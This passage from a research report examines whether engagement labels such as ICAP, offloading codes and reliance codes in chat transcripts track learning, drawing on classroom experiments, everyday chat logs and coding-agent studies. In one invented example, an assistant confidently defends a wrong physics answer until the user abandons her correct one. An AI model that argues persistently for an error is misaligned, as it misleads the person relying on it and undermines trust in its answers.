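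These results can be partly reconciled. Students learn to solve equations by solving them, so an assistant that solves them removes the practice. Students learn facts about gene editing mostly by reading, and those with AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. That average is evidence against assuming that assistants normally reduce learning, though the pooled experiments include specially designed tutors as well as ordinary chatbots.

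### Longer studies

Studies lasting minutes or a week are too short to show a lasting loss of skill. Aysa Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 participants took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in traditional ways. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes a month-long study in which dialogues with an AI helped people judge claims while it was present, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over the four weeks. That study had no comparison group, so accuracy may have fallen because the later claims were harder or the participants were more bored.

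The largest of the long studies followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. According to PPC Land, Strömberg, Lei and Wu found that generative AI raised homework scores by 18%, cut homework time by about a third and lowered closed-book exam scores by 20%. Contractor and Reyes report that the loss was concentrated among the pupils who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as non-users scored the same as them. Working time may therefore be a useful warning sign, but ICAP labels leave it out.

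*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which assistance helped people while they had it, with no detectable loss or gain afterwards. Other experiments show that access to an assistant can lower or raise unaided performance. But none of the experiments Aysa Fan reviewed assigned people to do more or less of the thinking. Researchers assigned the tool, and participants decided how to use it.

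### Which users the labels would have picked out

ICAP could still be useful if lower labels went to the people who learned less. Shen and Tamkin's experiment allows a rough check, because they watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the engineers who had AI into six styles of use. They did not use ICAP, so the labels below are this report's own interpretation, based on applying the coding rules of Zhuang and colleagues and of Weatherholtz and colleagues to the descriptions of each style.

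| How the engineer used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Label under Zhuang and colleagues' rules | Label under Weatherholtz and colleagues' rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | Passive or Active | Passive |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | Active | Passive |
| Had it debug or check code again and again | 4 | 24% | Active or Interactive | Active |
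| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | Active or Constructive | Constructive |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | Active | Active or Constructive |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | Active | Constructive |

Zhuang and colleagues' rules would have done badly at separating high scorers from low scorers. Because the rules rate questions without reasoning low, nearly everyone could be labeled Active, with scores from 24% to 86%. The engineers who kept sending their code back to be fixed had the lowest scores, but they could be labeled Interactive.

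Weatherholtz and colleagues' rules, which can credit a targeted question, separate the high scorers from the low scorers much better. In this experiment, the engineers who did well were the ones who asked questions to understand the code. The comparison can only suggest a hypothesis, because the groups had two to seven people each and the labels were chosen with the scores already known. A proper test would have coders label the conversations without knowing the quiz results.

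The labels do better in Liu and colleagues' second trial. Of the participants with the assistant, 61% said they had mainly used it to get answers, which most coders would label Passive. This group solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification, which coders would probably label Active, solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, so it is less likely that the second group was simply better at fractions.

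But the hint-seekers only matched the control group's 77%, and the participants who had the assistant but never used it solved 89%. Neither the control group nor these non-users produced transcripts. Someone who labelled every conversation in the trial would have seen Active users outperform Passive ones and might have concluded that asking for hints builds skill. They would have needed the unaided groups' scores to see that asking for hints probably just avoided a loss.

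In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, ICAP labels are more likely to understate learning than to overstate it. A research assistant read the chat logs and classified 61% of the AI users as working with the AI, 9% as having it do the work and 27% as doing both. The first group mostly asked it to explain concepts, which usually counts as Active or lower. Yet a week later these students scored about 0.24 standard deviations above the control group, although this estimate just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students with a low ICAP label may therefore still learn more than they would have without AI.

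Students who had the assistant do the work submitted essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, but their unaided essays a week later were no better. This group was only 9% of the users, or about seven people. Their requests could also have been labelled Active, since "write 500 words on the barriers to carbon capture" is specific academic content. The research assistant could distinguish them from the first group by checking who wrote the essay, which is a test for offloading.

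In all these comparisons, people chose their own style, which weakens the evidence. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. People who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help, so the raw difference doesn't show that the help slowed them down.

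Experiments that steer people towards one style are more informative. Contractor and Reyes found six that encouraged a random subset of learners to use the same assistant more like a tutor, by changing the assistant's instructions or giving the learners guidance. Later test scores rose in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written guidance made students paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores. The transcripts would presumably have looked better after the guidance, even though learning didn't improve.

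### Coding offloading and reliance directly

Some researchers code conversations for offloading or reliance rather than engagement. *Patterns of Student Cognitive Offloading to AI in Higher Education* analyses 3,047 ChatGPT messages that 46 undergraduates sent over a semester while preparing for exams. A language model sorted the messages using Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from remembering facts to creating something new. The most common level was "Analyse", at 27%.

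People then coded offloading as none, light or heavy, but only for 1,140 messages from 16 of the students. Heavy offloading clustered in "Create" conversations, in which students asked for things such as a draft argument or a piece of code. This is partly because asking for a draft hands over the drafting. Surprisingly, heavy offloading was more common among students with high grades. Sixteen students are too few to explain why, and the coding included no test of learning. Still, using heavy offloading to identify struggling students would have picked out the wrong people in this group.

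A request in such a log can have a high Bloom level even when the user's ICAP mode is low, because "Create" describes the task, whoever does it, and Constructive describes what the user did. If Carl asks the assistant for an original theory of why the pond behaves as it does, the task is "Create" but his own engagement is Passive or Active.

Offloading and ICAP mode can also vary independently. Suppose Ines types three sentences of her own about why the water falls, then asks the assistant to turn them into a full lab report. Her message is Constructive because she contributed an explanation, but her offloading is heavy because she handed over most of the writing. The offloading may be harmless in a physics course, but in a course on scientific writing she has skipped what she was supposed to practise. A coder can't tell which case applies without knowing the purpose of the task, which neither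 scheme supplies.

In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues devised four yes-or-no questions to assess reliance: was ChatGPT's answer correct, did it address what the student had asked, did the student follow it, and was the student's final answer correct? They applied these questions to 315 conversations in which 182 university students worked on quiz problems in autumn 2023. Their counts can be regrouped to show how often students followed each kind of advice.

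| ChatGPT's advice | Conversations | Student followed it | Correct final answers among those who followed | Correct final answers among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 65 of 131 (50%) | 35 of 81 (43%) |
| Correct but not relevant | 47 | 2 (4%) | 1 of 2 | 6 of 45 (13%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 17 of 30 (57%) | 9 of 26 (35%) |

In Zheng and colleagues' study, students followed ChatGPT's advice 54% of the time when it was wrong, only slightly less often than when it was right. This suggests that they had trouble telling good advice from bad. Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not over-rely on ChatGPT, because they more often got a problem wrong by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. But ChatGPT gave good advice almost four times as often as bad, so students had far more chances to ignore good advice.

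In the table, students who followed wrong advice got the right answer slightly more often than students who followed good advice. Perhaps ChatGPT failed on problems that students found easy, but some of the labels are also likely to be wrong. GPT-4o assigned the first three labels and agreed with people on a little over 85% of a very small set of test cases. If each label is right 85% of the time and the errors are independent, all three will be right in 61% of conversations.

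"Following" is also hard to define. In one example, a student asks for the formula that relates heat to entropy and gets the correct one, which divides the heat by the temperature. The student then divides by 20, but the correct answer divides by 293, presumably because the formula needs the temperature in kelvin. Zheng and colleagues code this as good advice that the student followed and misapplied, but when explaining the example, they write that the student did not follow it.

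They pair this case with one in which another student asked nearly the same question, got the same formula and answered correctly. An ICAP coder would give both messages the same label, probably Active. Zheng and colleagues could tell the students apart only because they had the submitted quiz answers, which most chat logs don't contain. Their scheme doesn't record how a student reached an answer. A student who copied the correct result and one who derived it from a hint can both count as "appropriate reliance", although they may do very differently on the next quiz.

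### Four misreadings

Suppose a nurse works out a child's dose of medicine on paper, then asks an assistant, "15 mg per kg for 18 kg?" It replies "270 mg", which matches her result. The transcript contains one short request and no reasoning, so a coder will label it Active at best. Someone looking for offloading will probably conclude that she handed over the calculation, although she had already done it herself.

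Such users may be common, since people often think before they type. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernandez Meijide and colleagues (2026) had adults do a workplace-style task, some with an assistant. The adults then had to explain the root cause of the problem without the assistant, as if their boss had asked in person. Heavy users did the task well however much effort they made, but they did substantially better on the unaided questions only if they had also put sustained effort into the task. How much someone uses an assistant is therefore a poor guide to how much she has thought. A tool could prompt users to enter their own answer before it gives one, which would put some of this thinking into the transcript. Recording the time between messages is easier but less reliable, because a user may spend a ten-minute gap on algebra or on a phone call.

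Pasted text causes the reverse mistake. A student who has no idea what happens to the pond's water level copies a message from a classmate: "I think it falls, because on the bottom the anchor only pushes aside its own volume. Is that right?" All three schemes for chat would label this message Constructive. The assistant says yes, and the student writes down an answer he still can't explain. He hasn't over-relied on the assistant, since it was right, and a coder would see no offloading to it, because he had already left the reasoning to his classmate.

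A platform could catch some of these cases by recording when users paste text, but this would also flag people who write their own notes elsewhere and paste them in. Software that detects AI writing is no better. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, a detector attributed 6.6% of the control group's first essays to AI, which those students were not allowed to use. Some may have cheated, and others may write in a style that resembles AI's. A more reliable check is to ask a follow-up question that the pasted text doesn't answer, such as what happens if the anchor is made of wood.

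When the user is an expert, a correct label can still lead to a wrong conclusion about loss of skill. A statistician who has reshaped data tables by hand for fifteen years now asks an assistant to do it, glances at the result and moves on. Her message is Passive or Active, and she has clearly offloaded the task. A student who sends the same message in his first week of statistics gets the same label, but he is skipping practice he needs. Aysa Fan distinguishes people using a skill they already have from people still forming one, and notes that the same person can be both, in different fields.

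*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Practice patterns that suggested reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had been on teams for two elite programming contests. The elite group may have used AI to supplement their practice while the others used it to replace practice, so the same visible pattern could come from either use.

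Experts may still lose a skill, which is the worry behind the contested colonoscopy study. We can't tell from the statistician's transcripts whether she is losing hers. Even if she is, it might not matter much if she can still spot a badly reshaped table.

Over-reliance can be hardest to detect in a long argument. Suppose Ines solves the pond puzzle correctly this time, writing that the water level falls and explaining why. The assistant wrongly replies that the level stays the same, because the pond supports the anchor's weight either way. She objects that an anchor on the bottom rests on the ground, and the assistant answers with a confident paragraph about the conservation of mass. She tries an example with a stone in a toy boat, gets another confident paragraph, and writes, "OK, that makes sense, thanks."

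Zhuang and colleagues' rules would probably label this thread Interactive, their highest level, and Weatherholtz and colleagues' rules would label it Constructive. Both labels would describe her engagement accurately, but neither would show that she over-relied on the assistant by giving up a right answer for a wrong one. Carl, who asked for the answer in four words and happened to get the correct one, would be labelled Passive, although he would leave better informed about the pond than she would.

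A coder who knows some physics and can see the answer Ines finally submits could catch her mistake using Zheng and colleagues' scheme. Without that answer, even a coder who spots the error has to guess whether her last message means she changed her mind or politely gave up on the assistant.

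## What the labels mean in open-ended work

Most people who open a general chat assistant want to get something done. Suppose Ines asks an assistant to help her write a letter objecting to her council's plan to drain a pond. She isn't taking a course in letter-writing, and nobody will ask her to write another letter next week without help, so an ICAP label on her messages is harder to interpret than it would be in a lesson.

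### What a lesson supplies

In a lesson, a coder can check whether a student has gone beyond the material by reading it. The coder has no such material for Ines's conversation. When she tells the assistant that the pond catches the overflow from the lane every March, she may just be reporting a fact, which takes little thought, but she still seems to meet the test for Constructive because the fact appears nowhere else in the conversation. Nearly everything people tell an assistant about their own lives and jobs is new in this way. The coding rules in *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* allow stating a constraint to count as Constructive, so the coder has to judge which constraints took any thought. For example, "Keep it to one page" probably took none, while "Don't blame the clerk, because we need her vote" probably took some.

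A lesson also has a known skill to practise. If the topic is equations, a student who explains a step is practising the right thing. A letter to a council, however, draws on local knowledge, tact, argument and prose, and a single label can't show which of these the user practised. If Ines works out the whole argument but leaves every sentence to the assistant, she practises arguing but not writing.

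Khan Academy can see how a student does on the next question, but a letter has no comparable later test. If the council drops its plan, Ines may have persuaded it, or the money may have run out. A panel of judges could rate the letter, but the assistant helped write it, so the rating wouldn't measure Ines's reasoning alone.

Finally, students in a lesson are supposed to learn, whether or not they want to, but Ines wants to keep the pond. If she gets a good letter in ten minutes and learns nothing, she may have got what she wanted, and a Passive label wouldn't indicate that anything went wrong. In the everyday logs, the LLM judge found that the opening message explicitly stated an aim to learn in only 32% of conversations.

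These conditions can also be met outside a classroom. In *Enhanced Self-Learning with Epistemologically-Informed LLM Dialogue* (Cao, Shigyo and colleagues, 2026), 26 adults who knew nothing about blockchain studied a set text on it with a chatbot. People who asked for elaboration and combined the answers tended to do well, while people who asked little and preferred direct answers often struggled. Everyone had the same material and a reason to learn it, so it makes sense to compare how they used the chatbot. But people who were already lost may have asked less because they didn't know what to ask.

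### One platform, three tasks

The university platform that Zhuang and colleagues studied lies between a lesson and open-ended work. Of its three tasks, writing practice materials for classmates is the most open, because there are many good ways to do it. It also had by far the largest share of Constructive and Interactive threads.

| Task | Threads | Passive | Active | Constructive | Interactive | Off-task |
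|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing materials | 393 | 26.0% | 26.2% | 19.3% | 21.6% | 6.9% |
| Reviewing classmates' work | 244 | 59.0% | 17.2% | 12.3% | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| Answering practice questions | 192 | 33.3% | 41.7% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 15.1% |

Excluding threads in which students only pressed buttons, the two highest modes together made up 41% of threads in writing, 19% in reviewing and 10% in practice. Including those threads lowers all three shares but keeps their order. By task sequence (one student's run of recorded actions on a task), the shares are about 20%, 8% and 6%.

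Zhuang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A student writing a question has a draft of her own to explain, defend and revise. A reviewer can ask the AI to judge someone else's work, and a student answering a question with one right answer mostly wants to check her own. The coding rules widen the gap because they count applying the AI's suggestions as a sign of Interactive engagement, and only a student with a draft has much to apply them to. But the Constructive share alone falls in the same order.

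The same student could therefore be labeled Passive on Monday and Constructive on Tuesday because she had moved from reviewing to writing. This is a problem for tracking a general assistant over time. If users started bringing it fewer drafts and more quick questions, the share of Constructive threads would fall, and the assistant would seem to be making people think less. Each task on this platform also had its own AI companion, so the data can't separate the effect of the task from that of the companion.

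Higher modes were associated with higher-rated work. Classmates rated the finished multiple-choice questions from 1 to 5. After adjustment for factors such as the author's earlier ratings and the reviewer's strictness, questions from Constructive or Interactive threads averaged 4.33 and those from Passive or Active threads averaged 4.08. The comparison covers only 98 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.47. When the analysis used one average rating per question, the difference was 0.22 and the interval just included zero.

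Even if the difference is real, the reasoning in the chat may not have caused it, because students who explain themselves well may also write good questions without help. Adjusting for earlier ratings should account for some of this, but Zhuang and colleagues couldn't repeat the comparison using only student authors who had an earlier rating. The AI was also available throughout, so the ratings measure what the student and the AI produced together. The experiments that took the assistant away showed that people can hand in much better work with AI and do no better alone.

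Students whose threads had the same ICAP label also differed in what they did next. In Passive threads about writing a question, students who had typed at least one request went back to their draft 1.39 times on average, compared with 0.95 times for students who had only pressed buttons. Typing even a vague request may mean a student has stopped to consider what she needs. But going back more often wasn't associated with higher ratings, so counting returns to the draft isn't a good substitute for the ICAP label either.

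The practice results, which compare students who consulted the AI with students who didn't, regardless of their ICAP mode, are mixed. After a wrong answer, students who wrote to the AI within 30 seconds were less likely to try again. Those who did try again were more likely to be right, perhaps because only the students who now understood the question did so. When students who didn't try again are included, those who had consulted the AI were not clearly more likely to reach a correct answer.

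### Coding and writing with a general assistant

*Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* covers 128,569 conversations that nobody designed to teach anything. They come from three public collections, with about half on coding and half on writing. The judge labeled 31.9% of the users' turns as showing some engagement and 4.9% as Constructive.

The first figure is easy to misread because a turn counts as engaged if it is Passive, Active or Constructive. "Thanks, that makes sense" therefore qualifies, but a request to start on something unrelated, such as a birthday message for a colleague, does not, even if the user phrased it carefully.

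| Collection | Coding: engaged | Coding: Constructive | Writing: engaged | Writing: Constructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 50.2% | 9.2% | 16.3% | 2.2% |
| LMSYS Chat | 45.3% | 5.4% | 15.3% | 1.5% |
| ShareChat | 45.0% | 15.2% | 33.1% | 5.2% |

In all three collections, coding conversations were more likely than writing conversations to contain at least one Constructive turn. After adjustment for conversation length, collection and whether the user had stated an aim to learn, the odds were 1.89 times as high for coding as for writing.

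One reading of the gap is that writers think less than programmers. Accepting a draft is easy, and no error message appears when a paragraph is weak. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes users who often accept AI text with little alteration when they could have formed their own arguments. On this reading, programmers reason more because they have to find out why their programs fail.

The other possible explanation is that writers put less of their thinking into their messages. Coders may label a turn Constructive only if the reasoning is explicit in the message. In one of the paper's Constructive examples, a user revising a report says that the original sentence hides the causal link, offers a new one and asks whether it is stronger. If the user had only pasted in the new sentence and typed "Better?", most coders would have labelled the turn Active, even though the revision was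 just as good. Programmers often need to describe what went wrong because the assistant can't see their screens, while writers can fix the draft in their own document without mentioning it.

The table allows a rough check on whether writers worked on the assistant's text but merely left out their reasons. If they did, many of their turns should move from Constructive to Active and still count as engaged. But most of the gap between coding and writing in the two larger collections comes from writers having far fewer engaged turns of any kind. Of the engaged turns in WildChat, 18% were Constructive in coding and 14% in writing, and in LMSYS Chat the figures were 12% and 10%. Writers may have been requesting one piece of text after another. But a writer who takes the first draft away, spends an hour rewriting it and comes back with a new request leaves the same record.

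Zhuang and colleagues' results suggest that people can show thought when they write with an AI. Of their students' tasks, writing had the most Constructive and Interactive threads. The students usually had a draft of their own, and the companion's role was to give feedback on it. A general assistant will write the first draft if the user asks. Perhaps the gap between coding and writing depends less on the kind of work than on whether the user or the assistant makes the first attempt.

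Some of the gap must come from unwritten thinking, because the coding rules can't detect it and writers have more opportunity for it. To find out how much, researchers would need to look beyond the chat. They could compare the assistant's draft with the text people finally use, the kind of similarity measure that *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* explores. Large changes would be good evidence that someone did more than paste, but an unchanged draft would be weaker evidence that they didn't, since a careful reader may agree with it.

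### Explanations, feedback and the missing outcomes

Constructive turns were more common in conversations where the assistant gave feedback or explanations. In *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction*, about 32% of the assistant's replies counted as scaffolding. Among conversations with at least one such reply, the share of Constructive turns was higher when the assistant gave feedback on the user's own attempt. The difference was 14.7 percentage points where the user had stated an aim to learn and 6.7 points elsewhere. The corresponding differences for explanations were 6.7 and 3.0 points.

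The result for feedback partly reflects how feedback is defined. A reply counts as feedback only if it evaluates something the user has offered, such as a diagnosis or a revised sentence, and a user who offers one of those has often just written a Constructive turn. The order of the turns supports this suspicion, because feedback made a Constructive turn more likely to come next only when the user's previous turn had been Passive. If feedback generally prompted reasoning, it should have had the same effect after other kinds of turns.

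Explanations look more promising. The odds of a Constructive next turn from the user were 1.7 to 2.9 times as high after a reply that explained something, whether the user's previous turn had been Constructive, Active or Passive. But people who want to understand a problem are more likely both to get explanations and to reason about them. Giving or withholding explanations at random could show whether they cause the difference.

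Questions from the assistant tended to go with fewer Constructive turns, especially among users who had said they wanted to learn. This is surprising because Socratic questioning is a standard way to get students to reason. One possible reason is that a user can answer many questions in a word. Another is that the judge was bad at recognising useful questions. When people checked 35 replies it had labelled as questioning, they agreed with only 19 of the labels.

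These findings don't show whether anyone learned anything. The logs contain no tests or records of what users knew beforehand, and they can't be used to follow the same person from month to month. The paper acknowledges this and describes its labels as signs of behaviour, though its title says that informal learning "emerges". Inferring learning from the behaviour requires assuming that the order of modes found in lessons also holds here. The 4.9% may include both people working something out for the first time and experienced programmers thinking aloud about things they have known for years. For example, both a beginner who had just understood an explanation and a programmer who had fixed the same fault many times could ask whether the fault would still occur if a stored value expired earlier.

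### Scoring exploration as well as engagement

Holstein, Diener and Spitzer (2025), in *From Consumption to Collaboration*, propose a different measure, which they designed for tasks with no answer key, such as business strategy and career planning. They divide a conversation into segments and classify each one in two ways. In exploration, the user looks for new possibilities, and in exploitation she develops one she already has. Her engagement is "constructive" if she follows up on replies, relates them to her own situation or challenges them, and "detrimental" if she just takes what the assistant gives her. Each score is a simple share:

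$$\text{exploration} = \frac{\text{exploratory segments}}{\text{all segments}}, \qquad \text{engagement} = \frac{\text{constructive segments}}{\text{all segments}}.$$

They illustrate it with an invented conversation of seven prompts. A user who wants to build a market-analysis tool asks what problems small businesses have with market data and follows up about particular industries. The user then turns to pricing and asks how to design a free version with paid extras. The next two prompts are bare instructions to name the best pricing strategy and to implement a testing strategy. The last prompt is a broader question about attracting customers. GPT-4o coded four of the seven prompts as exploratory (57.14%) and five as constructive (71.43%).

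The exploration score measures whether the user looked at alternatives, which ICAP does not. Ines could reason very carefully about her letter and never consider whether a petition would work better. That omission is worth measuring because, in open-ended work, choosing the wrong approach can matter more than carrying out the right one badly. Holstein and colleagues also allow for detrimental exploration, as when someone collects twenty ideas from the assistant and thinks about none of them.

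The example doesn't follow the stated method, however, because Holstein and colleagues calculated the published percentages from single prompts instead of segments. A new segment is supposed to begin only when the user switches between exploration and exploitation. The seven prompts should therefore form three segments, two of them exploratory, which gives an exploration score of 67%. The middle segment has one constructive prompt and two detrimental ones, so the engagement score could be either 67% or 100%, depending on how a coder treats a mixed segment.

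"Constructive" also has a lower threshold here than in ICAP. The opening question about small businesses counts as constructive, but under Zhuang and colleagues' rules a specific question with no reasoning is Active. The word "detrimental" implies harm that nobody has measured. A product manager who has run dozens of pricing tests may lose nothing by telling the assistant to set up another.

Nobody has yet validated the two scores. Holstein and colleagues say that future studies need to test whether coders can apply the categories reliably and whether the patterns are associated with better or worse output. Both tests would be useful, but the quality of output made with an assistant would not show whether the user had gained or lost ability.

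### From doing the work to checking it

Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, about how they use AI. According to the summary in *Who Thinks First?* (2026), workers with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. Respondents also said their effort shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's answers into their work.

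If that is accurate, much of the important thinking now happens after the assistant replies, and often outside the chat. Ines might read in the assistant's draft that the pond last flooded in 2019, find in the council's minutes that it was 2021, and correct the date in her own copy. The transcript would end with the draft, or with "thanks". If she had typed "Are you sure about 2019?" and accepted the reply, she would have left more evidence of engagement but done less checking. *Who Thinks First?* also cites research in which knowledge workers with AI were more likely to get a task wrong when it was beyond the system's abilities, so whether the user checks matters a great deal on such tasks.

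Research on whether AI use weakens critical thinking is mixed. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) contrasts a study by Gerlich, in which frequent users of AI tools had weaker critical thinking, with one by Suriano and colleagues, in which structured conversations with ChatGPT improved students' critical thinking. Both findings could be true. Gerlich found an association, and people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. The conversations Suriano and colleagues studied were structured, and most office use isn't.

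It may also matter when the user does her thinking. *Who Thinks First?* argues that the main concern is people who delegate a judgement before they have formed a view. Suppose Ines gives the assistant her three objections and asks it to attack them. Carl, who is also writing to the council, asks for three objections and then criticises those. Both threads could be coded Constructive, although only Ines had to come up with an argument. A coder could easily record who proposed each main idea first, as long as the user hadn't settled on one before opening the chat.

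### When one instruction starts hours of work

A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, edits programs and runs commands between the user's messages. One instruction can start work that would take a skilled person hours, so a long and complicated project may contain very little that the user wrote.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each user message set off around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred, and about 2,400 words of output. An ICAP coder would therefore have about four user messages to judge, alongside nearly 10,000 words from the agent. One message with a reason in it would move the Constructive share from 0% to 25%. The analysis leaves out automated runs, which are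 a substantial part of all use and may contain no messages from a person.

The agent did more per message when the user knew more about the task. A novice's message typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to twelve actions and 3,200 words. A person who hands over a lot of work at once may therefore know exactly what to ask for. In one of Anthropic's examples, an accountant who has never used Python tells the agent which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, then catches a case that the script handles wrongly. Her list of rules might get only an Active label because she gives no reasons for them.

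Anthropic also had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and judge who made them. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. For open-ended work, this breakdown may be more informative than an ICAP label, since it indicates which parts of the job the person kept. But it might count a planning decision both for someone who thinks through a plan and for someone who picks the first of three plans the agent suggests.

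Sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise ended in verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. Verified success means the work appeared to succeed and left hard evidence, such as passing tests. But the model rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. The rating also describes the expertise users already had rather than what they learned during the session. Constructive labels could likewise predict good results because they reflect existing expertise.

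Users can also delegate understanding. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes an analysis of 11,579 sessions in which developers seldom specified a task fully at the start. They refined their requests as they went and left much of the comprehension and checking to the agent. In another set of 6,000 sessions, only 44% of the code that agents wrote remained in the final version. Developers may have read and rejected some of the rest, but agents may also have replaced their own code.

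According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code work without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Experienced users may have learned when the agent is reliable, or they may have stopped paying attention. Asking them how they feel wouldn't show which. In the survey that accompanies Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the people who automated the most were also the most optimistic about their pay, their job security and the meaning of their work. The Turkish pupils who used the ordinary chatbot also felt fine about their learning.

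In two small studies, researchers watched people work with an agent. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) gave four software engineers a prewritten prompt that asked for a script to find a particular Excel file in a folder and copy its data into a new workbook. The engineers were attentive at first. Three looked through the files before starting, and most reviewed the agent's plan. Once the agent began to write and run code, two looked around the room, and a third said, "I'm not reading all of that." Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did.

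Counting functions is a poor test of understanding, and these engineers could check the result by opening the new Excel file. Still, a transcript would not have shown the careful start or the loss of attention. All four transcripts would have opened with the same prompt, which none of the engineers wrote.

Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded what people asked for, what they did on screen and what they could explain afterwards. Ten experienced developers spent up to two and a quarter hours adding features to an unfamiliar program with GitHub Copilot. Four did well on both the automated tests and the explanations, and four did relatively badly on both. The remaining two had very different results.

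| | Developer P06 | Developer P08 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, out of 136 | 112 | 31 |
| Understanding score, out of 14 | 0 | 10 |
| Prompts that asked the agent to check its work | 29.5% | 6.5% |
| Time spent watching the agent work | 11.7% | 38.0% |

P06 told the researchers, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Yet about a quarter of the prompts asked the agent to inspect or explain something, and others included error messages or prescribed steps for finding a fault. Most of these would count as at least Active, and the targeted questions could count as Constructive under Weatherholtz and colleagues' rules. Under Holstein and colleagues' scheme, the requests to check the work might also count as a form of critical examination. Across the ten developers, though, the half with lower understanding scores made such requests more often, in 21.9% of prompts compared with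 15.2%.

With ten people, that difference could easily be chance. The understanding scores also cover only the first two of six tasks, while the test results cover all six. But even one case shows that someone can send an agent sensible, specific prompts and get a working program without being able to explain it.

Qiao and colleagues found this out by asking developers after each task how they had worked and how their solution worked. They graded the second answer against the submitted code, so a general account of how such features work wasn't enough. A similar check could work for writing. Someone could ask Ines why her letter opens with the flooding, and what she would say if the council offered to keep a smaller pond.
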